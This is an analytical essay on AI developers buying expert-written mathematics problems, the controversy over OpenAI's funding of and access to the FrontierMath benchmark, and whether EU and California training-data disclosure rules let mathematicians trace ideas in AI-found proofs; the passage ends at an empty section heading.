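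- If the developer keeps the problem as a test, the model does not train on it at all. Staff can still try many experimental models on the problem and keep the training method that scores best.

A developer that discloses only that it bought mathematics problems therefore leaves open whether its model could have learned the experts' methods.

### What the work costs

Nobody publishes reliable totals for this market. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Surge AI's 2025 valuation at $25 billion and Turing's at $2.2 billion.

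The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

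The great majority of the experts signed up with Mercor are probably waiting for a project. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid". According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) found an average rate of $86 an hour on Mercor's website. At that rate, $410 million pays for about 4.8 million hours, or 4,600 people working full-time for six months. Even if most contractors work only a few hours a week, those working would be a small fraction of the five million.

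Mathematicians earn much less than the $1,000 an hour in the Advisor Perspectives headline. The table lists the rates from Ericson's account and four advertisements: the Mercor one above, Mercor's *Mathematician*, *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* and OpenTrain AI's *Mathematics Research Collaborator* (2026).

| Work | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of a school-competition problem | $15 or $45 each, depending on difficulty | Ericson |
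| Graduate-level problem that AI fails to solve | $50 each, more for top contributors | Ericson |
| "Research-grade" problems with solutions | $40–60 an hour | Mercor |
| Research- or competition-level problems, and grading of proofs | $40–75 an hour | Mercor |
| Original graduate-level problems with solutions | $60–80 an hour, rising with seniority | *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* |
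| Hard problems, and reviews of research papers and model proofs | $80–110 an hour | OpenTrain AI |

### Secrecy, ownership and work from past jobs

In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) found that most deals for training data stay private. Of 24 major deals they could document, only seven paid the people who created the material. Experts who write to order do better, because the buyer typically pays for their hours and adds a fee for the intermediary. A mathematician can therefore be paid for writing a new exercise but not for a published theorem that the same developer collects from the web.

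Under US law, an independent contractor normally keeps the copyright in a text unless they sign it over in writing, so a careful buyer will ask them to. A confidentiality clause can matter more to the mathematician, because copyright does not cover ideas, while the clause may stop them from publishing the solution or using it as evidence in a dispute over priority. Some experts are instead hired as employees, and the employer usually owns the copyright from the start. One advertisement on hackajob offers research mathematicians 8 to 20 hours a week as employees of a company called Cincinnatus, placed at a leading AI lab.

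Mercor promises in its mathematics advertisement that the work will not involve confidential information from "any employer, client, or institution". This covers a bank's spreadsheet more clearly than a mathematician's notebook. A lemma that three people worked out together may not be any institution's confidential information, but if one of them sells it, the other two lose control of it.

In other professions, developers want knowledge from people's past jobs. Foody said on stage in October 2025 that AI labs were hiring former senior employees of banks, consultancies and law firms for their industry knowledge (Zeff, 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*). This is cheaper than contracting with the firms for their data. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the intermediary Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from current and former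 jobs, after removing confidential details. A document can still reveal a method after the contractor deletes the client's name, as de-identified chats can. The equivalent for a mathematician would be uploading a joint draft or a paper received for refereeing, but there is no public evidence that an intermediary has asked mathematicians for either.

Intermediaries can also lose control of the data they hold. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost its work with Meta because of a security breach.

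### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Outsiders know more about one purchase of expert-written mathematics than about any other because a contractor complained about it publicly. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of difficult, unpublished math problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. The mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or type them into the online editor Overleaf. Many people took these precautions to mean that no AI company would see the problems.

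On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper. A contractor then pointed out in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI had not told contributors who was paying for the benchmark. The contractor believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known either.

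Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the agreement under which OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to all the problem statements and all the solutions except 50 that Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models as often as it liked, which its competitors could not do.

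Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a comment on the post. He said that the contract with OpenAI had barred Epoch AI from naming the company as its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Some contributing mathematicians had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell all of them that an AI lab was involved.

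Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. When a reader urged him to get the promise in writing, a contributing mathematician replied that this would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Other readers thought the main benefit to OpenAI was being able to use FrontierMath to choose between training methods, which a ban on training would not prevent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access when training o3. OpenAI later said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

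Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model independently. The withheld set needed for that test was still in preparation, although Besiroglu had described it as if it already existed. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

A later correction to the benchmark might provide evidence of whether a model trained on the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI fixed 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12 more. Where the original reference answer was wrong, a model that gave the same wrong answer might have made a natural error of its own. But if it repeated several mistakes that no sensible calculation would produce, it had probably trained on the answer key.

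Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. The benchmark's page now carries a notice that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI kept sole ownership of a newer collection of unsolved problems, described in its *About FrontierMath*. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions to these problems, but Epoch AI states that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Mathematicians considering contributing can now find out who else will have access, but they still can't check what a buyer does with the material.

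### Could a purchased lemma become a model's discovery?

Developers buy research-level mathematics, including FrontierMath's hardest tier. In *Mathematics Research Collaborator (Part-time)*, Mercor seeks people "whose own research sits at the frontier" to write problems for training and testing models. In another advertisement, Mercor lists the Clay Research Fellowship, one of the most prestigious awards for young mathematicians, among the honours it looks for. But Turing has advertised for problems at the level of school olympiads, and Ericson's Lean work was at that level or below. Outsiders do not know how much of the mathematics that developers buy is research-level.

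Money would not be much of an obstacle. If an intermediary passes on two thirds of what it charges, a mathematician who earns $75 an hour costs the developer about $112 an hour. For $10 million, a thousandth of the estimated spending in 2025, the developer could pay for about 4,400 problems at 20 hours each. That is more than the number of open problems that OpenAI gave its model for the October release.

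Buyers also have a reason to prefer material that a literature search cannot find. A case study by the recruitment company Prolific describes an AI developer that wanted problems with detailed solution paths. The developer insisted on original problems because its models had learned to recognise problems and answers already on the internet.

#### Is the material specific enough?

A good problem often depends on one clever step. Snorkel AI offered to pay Ericson only for problems that an AI model failed to solve, which gave contributors an incentive to use tricks that models had not seen. A mathematician's own unpublished lemmas would be an obvious source of such tricks.

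Experts are unlikely to sell their best lemmas, though. Twenty hours at $75 comes to $1,500, and a good paper is worth far more to someone looking for a permanent job. The lemmas most likely to end up in training data are those their owners think too minor to publish. Feng and colleagues suspected that many apparently new solutions to Erdős problems were of this kind. A purchased lemma is therefore a plausible source for a minor result, but a much less plausible source for the main idea behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unless the seller did not realize what it could be used for.

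Experts can also pass on an idea without submitting a lemma. Advertisements from OpenTrain AI and Mercor list "conjecture exploration" among the tasks on which mathematicians judge a model's output. An expert who comments that a model's attempt to prove a conjecture fails, but that a related approach might work, gives the developer research advice on what may be an open problem. The advertisements do not name any conjectures, and no public record shows what the experts wrote.

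#### Would the expert notice?

Stephen Miller recognised his own argument in OpenAI's sphere-packing manuscript, and he could point to a paper from 2016. An expert who had sold a lemma would know it just as well but might never see the proof that used it, especially if the proof was in one of 722 manuscripts and used different notation. Some experts would not know which developer had bought their work, though Mercor says its project invitations now name the client, which should help. Even an expert who recognised the lemma might have signed a contract that forbids showing anyone the original.

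There is no public evidence that any AI proof of 2026 used a lemma that a developer had bought. The lack of complaints is slightly reassuring, since mathematicians have openly criticised OpenAI. But confidentiality clauses would discourage the people who could provide evidence from coming forward.

An expert could also be the common source behind two companies' similar proofs, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor.

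#### What the models mostly learn

Defenders of the practice can reply that purchased data mainly teaches general skills, such as trying several approaches and noticing gaps in an argument. *Feeding the machine* gives some support for this in mathematics, where OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 became good by working through many problems by trial and error, with only a few examples of human reasoning.

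In other fields the evidence is less favourable. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois told The Verge that if models generalised as developers hope, they would need less human data as they improved. By late 2025 developers were buying more, and much of the models' improvement came from datasets made for particular applications. Mercor's growth in 2026 suggests that demand has not fallen since.

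In mathematics, the results of 2026 still favour the defenders. It is hard to imagine that purchased lemmas contained the missing step for each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. General skill must account for most of this success, though a purchased idea could have been decisive in a few cases.

Work that builds on a purchased idea can still be original. If a model combines a purchased lemma with other ideas to prove a new theorem, the theorem is original, but the lemma is still not the model's own idea. In 1694 the Marquis de l'Hôpital offered the mathematician Johann Bernoulli 300 livres a year to work on problems for him and keep the discoveries from everyone else. Two years later l'Hôpital published the first textbook on differential calculus, which included Bernoulli's method for finding limits, still known as l'Hôpital's rule. The preface thanked Bernoulli only in general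 terms. Bernoulli had agreed to the arrangement and taken the money, but readers could not tell which of the discoveries l'Hôpital had bought.

### What buyers could disclose

A developer could describe the mathematics it bought without publishing it. When it announces a discovery, it could state which fields its purchased data covered, when the experts wrote it, and whether they worked on open problems or used unpublished results. The fields would need to be specific, such as "approximation of infinite groups" rather than "group theory". If OpenAI had bought nothing on that subject before August 2026, purchased data would be an unlikely source for the non-sofic group. If it had bought fifty problems on the subject, an auditor could start by examining those.

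The developer should also explain whether the model trained on the experts' solutions, on rubrics based on them, or only on final answers. Competitors might learn from these details where the developer thought its model was weak. That would hurt the developer if it published the list when it ordered the data, but would hurt it less by the time a finished proof comes out.

Intermediaries could make later checks much easier by asking contributors whether each solution they submit depends on unpublished work of their own or a colleague's. The developer would then have a short list of sensitive items to compare with a new proof. Contracts could also allow experts to show their submission to a neutral mathematician if they think it has appeared in a model's output.

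Crediting everyone who wrote a training problem would make little sense, just as authors do not thank whoever wrote the exercises in their old textbooks. A complete list would also help competitors recruit, and some contributors would rather their departments did not know about the work. Developers could let contributors choose whether to be named, but naming them does not ensure that they are informed. Some mathematicians named as authors on the FrontierMath paper apparently did not know that OpenAI was paying.

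Credit matters much more when a particular expert's idea appears in a proof. When mathematicians use an unpublished lemma that a colleague told them about, they cite it as a "personal communication" and name the colleague. A developer could do the same for a lemma it bought, with the expert's permission, as long as someone had kept a record of who wrote it.

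## What developers disclose now and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic publish no record of who wrote the mathematics they buy. They describe their training data in the summaries that the European Union and California now require, and in system cards, which are released with new models and cover training, testing and risks. A mathematician can learn from these documents what kinds of material a developer used, but rarely whether it included a particular idea.

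### System cards

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes their training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web content, open and private datasets, and material generated by other models. In the Claude Opus 5 card, the sections on training data, crowd workers, and Anthropic's usage policy all fit on one page.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is about as general. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, like its other models, on public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The last category could include a pupil's homework questions, a contractor's worked solutions and Andreas Thom's conversations about expander matching. The description would be true whether OpenAI trained on all of Thom's conversations or none of them.

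### Developers that open their data

Anyone can search all the data used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. IBM is also unusually open about its Granite models, though in a different way.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure such differences in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, was 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may have occurred because the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data and assessed xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time.

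According to the index, IBM was the only company that gave outsiders enough detail to reconstruct its training data, and it also let auditors and other outside parties see the data. Reconstructing a corpus takes far more work than searching one that is already indexed, but access for auditors is close to what people would need to resolve a dispute over a proof. The disputed proofs of 2026 came from OpenAI's models, not from IBM's Granite or from OLMo.

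### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training and applies to open models too.

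| Material | What the developer has to report | What a mathematician can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest | Whether the developer used a very large, well-known collection |
| Web pages it collected | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site and the most relevant domains | At best, that the crawler collected pages from a certain site |
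| Licensed archives | Whether it has any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video | Not which publisher supplied them |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually very little |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | That some chats went into training, but not whose |
| Synthetic data | The released models that produced it, and some information about unreleased ones | Which other summaries to read |
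| Expert-written data | A description in prose | Whatever the developer chose to describe |
| Documents a model reads while working | Nothing, unless the model learns from them | Nothing |

The last row leaves out the cached internet that OpenAI's agents could read while they worked on Navier–Stokes. The European Commission accepts that such material can strongly affect a model's output, but Article 53 refers only to training, so developers need not disclose it.

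The threshold for a "large" dataset lets developers use most collections of mathematics without naming them. A developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for the same type of content, such as text or images. RedPajama, an open training corpus, contains about 28 billion tokens of papers collected in 2023 from arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics. A developer that used more than about 930 billion tokens from public text datasets could include that whole collection without naming it.

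#### Web domains

The form requires much more detail about websites. A developer has to list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A domain here means something like columbia.edu, so even a complete list would show that a developer had crawled Columbia University's websites but not whether it had taken a particular professor's lecture notes.

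OpenAI and Anthropic list no domains. OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic also gives categories and adds that the sites include "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which tracks the summaries, found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

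Giving only categories probably does not satisfy the requirement, because the most specific text, the instructions on the form, calls for a list and suggests a downloadable file. The European Commission also promises rightsholders a list of the top 10% in its *General FAQ* and its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Developers do have an argument for giving categories, since the Commission's notice accompanying the form refers to a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form".

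The AI Accountability Lab also complains that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which versions they used. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated snapshots, each with a public index of the pages in it. If OpenAI named the snapshots, which would take one line on the form, a mathematician could look up whether a particular blog post was in the raw material, though not whether OpenAI's filters removed it.

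The Commission recommends that a developer answer questions from people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, about domains it doesn't list. Martin Hairer, for example, could ask whether a developer had trained on content from his website, where he had left the forgotten sketch of his First Proof answer. The developer would not have to reply, and if it said yes, he still would not know whether the sketch was among the pages it used.

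#### Chats and paid experts

The form has two questions about user data. OpenAI answered no when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, and yes when asked about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer is unsurprising because OpenAI dated the summary the day before the model went on sale in Europe, but someone who read only that answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used chats.

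Expert-written data belongs under the heading "other sources". OpenAI reports there that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many kinds of task. Its one example is data that experienced professionals produced to represent "real-world knowledge work". The entry does not mention mathematics. Anthropic's entry under the same heading covers only physical texts, so its summary does not show whether mathematicians wrote problems or proofs for Claude Opus 5.

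#### Why the form is a poor fit for ideas

The European Commission says the summary should, among other things, help researchers evaluate a model's limitations. But to protect trade secrets, it requires specific details only where people need them to exercise a right under EU law. A novelist whose book is in the training data may have a copyright to enforce, but a mathematician has no comparable right over an idea. Under this test, the Commission therefore has little reason to make developers disclose where an idea came from.

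Data protection law offers a better route for private chats. Thom, who works in Dresden, can ask OpenAI for the personal data it holds about him and its purposes for using them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, so a mathematician's half-finished argument in ChatGPT probably is too, as long as OpenAI can link it to the person who typed it. If OpenAI has de-identified the text, it could reply that it can no longer tell whose it is. Thom could then supply the original conversations to help OpenAI search for it.

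Such a request might show whether OpenAI had trained on Thom's own conversations, which the public summary cannot show. Even if OpenAI had not, the same idea could have come from his colleague's account or from someone else's preprint.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission rules out checking whether specific content was in the training data, so a mathematician can't ask the office to check whether the data included a particular lemma.

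Another part of Article 53 requires developers to prepare more detailed documentation, including where the data came from and how they selected it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The office must keep any trade secrets confidential. Even this documentation describes a corpus only in general terms, so it would more likely show whether OpenAI had bought problems on infinite groups than whether one of those problems contained a particular argument.

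The largest companies were slow to comply. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that an official described them in March as hesitant to share information, while some smaller developers had been forthcoming. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The law requires a summary by the time a model goes on the market, but OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.2, which it had released the previous December, is dated 30 July.

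The Dublin researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* records that they had found 80 by early December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company whose summary they could find, but they have since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The threat of fines has probably contributed to the increase, though some of it may come from new models and more searching.

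The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
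| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

Most of the developers at the top of the list are small and build on open data. They have fewer licensing deals to protect and have usually published the details already. The usefulness grades mainly reflect how well people could use a summary to enforce their rights, so a high grade would not mean that anyone could trace an idea.

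The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it has found none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used in Codex. They also include IBM's Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, so even the company with the highest transparency score seems not to have published the one document that European law prescribes. The lab calls its list preliminary, and some of these models may share a summary with a related model. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary, and OpenAI might not need another for Sol if Luna is Sol's base model.

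At the start of September, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, which it did not name. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the form itself is too weak, because the Commission accepts broad ranges where it could have required exact figures for the size, composition and provenance of datasets. OpenAI's "more than 10 trillion tokens" could describe a corpus of 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. Exact figures would help answer statistical questions, such as how much of a corpus is mathematics. A full account of provenance would identify the archives to search, but someone would still have to search them.

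### Models that nobody outside can use

The European duty begins when a developer places a model on the market. California's law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, applies when a developer makes a system "publicly available to Californians". Many of the most famous proofs of 2026, including OpenAI's for Navier–Stokes and Anthropic's for VP ≠ VNP, came from internal models that met neither condition at the time.

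According to the AI Act's preamble, the duties do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that publishes a proof is not obviously selling a service. A mathematician could argue that training on private drafts affects people's rights, but would first need some evidence that it had happened.

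The developer may publish a summary later if it releases the model, but that summary may not describe the version that found the proof. The summary for GPT-6 Astra covers data collected as late as 6 August 2026, after an internal version of Astra had produced OpenAI's ten August results. The summary could therefore cover data containing an idea that was absent from the internal version's data, and it gives no separate cutoff for that version.

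OpenAI also states in that summary that its description of the types and quantities of data applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The European Commission expects developers to update the summary every six months if further training makes that necessary, or sooner if the new data would change it substantially. Six months is a long time for a model in continuous training, given that the Navier–Stokes model went from the start of its training to a finished proof in about a week.

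One part of the European form does cover unreleased models. A developer that trains a public model on text from an unreleased one must provide information about the unreleased model, including a general description of its training data if people need this to exercise their rights. Anthropic reports that some of Claude Opus 5's synthetic training data came from Anthropic models "not available on the market", but not what data those models were trained on.

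### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 subjects that a developer has to document. They are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- what the data does for the system
- how many data points the datasets contain
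- what kinds of data points these are
- whether copyright, patents or trademarks protect any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
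- whether the developer used synthetic data

Some of these disclosures could help in a dispute over a proof. If OpenAI had to name the owner of every dataset and the date it first used each one, a mathematician could check whether the company had acquired a particular publisher's archive before a proof appeared. But the statute requires only a "high-level summary", and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the statute does not define the term.

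The statute also counts testing and validating a system as training it. A collection of private test problems such as FrontierMath therefore falls under the law even if the developer used it only to test a model. This broad definition makes developers account for more data, but if a developer describes all of it together, readers assessing a claim of originality can't tell from the description which problems the model learned from and which were used only to test it.

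#### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems in one document. It lists the same sources as OpenAI's system cards, plus synthetic data. Popular AI reports that OpenAI says its data collection began around 2018. In the European summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The 2013 date may refer to the age of an older web archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. Without an explanation, neither date is reliable enough to help establish when a source entered the data.

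PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad, without details of individual datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says other companies seem to have waited for these filings and will probably copy their approach. If nobody challenges the level of detail, disclosing general categories may become the accepted way to comply.

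AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a state assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Department of Justice has asked for funding for this work. Private individuals can also sue under that law, but only if they have lost money or property. A mathematician who lost priority for a theorem would find such a loss hard to show.

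#### xAI's challenge

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to stop it. The company, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

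In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

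MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that several AI researchers and two organisations filed a brief supporting California. They argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data, and that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination". This argument is the most relevant to the dispute over discoveries, because a model can appear to reason its way to a benchmark answer or a discovery when it is recalling it from its training data. But developers' disclosures so far are too general to expose contamination, so the brief makes a better case for a stronger law than for the current one.

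The appeal matters to mathematicians mainly because it could limit what later laws can require. The research organisation LawAI warns that xAI's arguments would also call into question two broader AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts have similar worries, even if xAI does not win outright. If a state cannot make a company publish general categories of data, it probably cannot make the company offer a public search service.

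### Proposals that go further

California's legislators have considered requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a model's training data. This disclosure would be more useful than any general summary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel asked legislators at a December 2025 hearing not to impose the requirement, and pointed to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders.

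The European Commission is considering something similar. In its July 2026 reply to the European Parliament, it promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help copyright holders get the information they need. It is also reviewing whether they have adequate access to information about training data, and could propose a targeted law in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

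With such a right, Stephen Miller could find out whether OpenAI had trained Astra on his 2016 paper, if he still held the copyright. Mathematicians often sign it over to a journal's publisher, who would then have the right to ask instead. Publishers want to know about copying because they sell licences, but they have little reason to investigate whether a model learned one author's argument. The rule would work better for mathematicians if it let authors ask about their own papers, whoever owns the copyright. It could also cover unpublished drafts, which usually still belong to the people who wrote them.

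## Arguments for and against secrecy in frontier development

No law yet requires a developer to tell a mathematician whether a particular lemma was in its training data, so each company decides how much to reveal. Defenders of secrecy can argue that competitors would copy a published data recipe, that copyright holders would sue, that the data contains private information, and that openness could help people build dangerous systems.

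### The case for secrecy

A data recipe covers which sources a developer uses, how it filters them, in what proportions it mixes them and what it pays experts to write. Finding a good one takes many expensive training runs, and a competitor who read it would get the benefit without paying for those runs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

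This is a good reason to keep the recipe secret, but most questions about where an idea came from can be answered without it. If OpenAI disclosed that no document in its training data connected Kun's theorem with the Kun–Thom theorem, a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model. Recipes also lose value as new models replace old ones, so a developer could protect much of its advantage by waiting a year before disclosing the details. IBM and the Allen Institute for AI already disclose far more, but neither has a leading frontier model to protect, so their example doesn't show how much disclosure would hurt OpenAI.

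The fear of lawsuits is also reasonable. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A published list of works would help other copyright holders decide whether to sue, and even a developer that expects to win has to pay its lawyers. This helps explain why developers stay silent, but it is a weaker justification for secrecy, because if a developer did copy works unlawfully, secrecy makes it harder for the copyright holders to seek compensation. A company that discloses alone also attracts lawsuits that its silent competitors avoid, which is an argument for requiring all of them to disclose.

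Privacy is a strong argument against publishing user data. A mathematician who fears that a model learned from an unfinished proof is unlikely to want the developer to post the conversation online. However, to answer Buckmaster's question about his Codex sessions, OpenAI only needed to search for the drafts and tell him and Alpöge the result. Privacy is a weaker objection to letting an auditor examine the data confidentially, since OpenAI already has contractors read some users' chats.

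The argument from misuse is most convincing for subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, where a public search service might lead someone to dangerous material. The methods that make a model good at mathematics may also be dangerous, even though mathematics itself seems harmless by comparison. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often assume that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general. If that is right, a detailed account of how OpenAI trained the Navier–Stokes model could help a less careful company build a powerful general system.

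Someone who worries about a race between AI companies has a reason other than profit to favour secrecy. But a company protecting its lead would withhold the same details as one trying to slow the race, so outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a refusal to disclose. It is also hard to see how anyone could misuse knowledge of whether a particular lemma was in a model's training data.

These arguments against publishing training data are much weaker against supervised access, in which a few outsiders examine the data in confidence and publish only their conclusions.

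### The case for openness

Anyone can check a proof, whoever made it, which is an obvious reply to Mossel's argument that a claim nobody can check is not scientific. Mathematicians have accepted results from secretive people before. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving thirty problems that came down to cubic equations, without revealing his method. Others could check his answers by putting them into the equations.

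Tartaglia's correct answers in the contest did not show where he had got the method. Scipione del Ferro had found one about twenty years earlier and told only a few people, including the man who became Tartaglia's opponent. Tartaglia said he had worked it out himself, but his answers were equally consistent with his having heard it from somebody. Similarly, a Lean-checked proof from a closed model does not show whether the model found the proof itself or got it from its training data.

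The Leiden Declaration's working group holds that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. A published proof can meet this standard even if the model that found it is closed, because the reader needs only the proof. But a reader would need a company's own records to test its claim that its model had the key idea first, so that claim does not meet the standard.

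#### Theorems as advertising

Companies also use theorems to sell products. Alper and colleagues object that publicity about AI results undervalues the earlier human work and treats particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, adds that the media repeat the industry's publicity uncritically (Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). A company could reply that universities issue press releases too, that an advertisement can be true, and that its marketing budget has paid for theorems that everyone is now free to use.

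That is a fair defence of publicity for a theorem, but it doesn't cover a claim that the model is original when only the company has the evidence. US advertising law has a sensible standard for such cases. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making the claim. Before applying the standard, a regulator would have to decide that announcing a proof advertises a product. But a developer could adopt it voluntarily by searching its training data before describing an idea as new.

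#### Competing with customers

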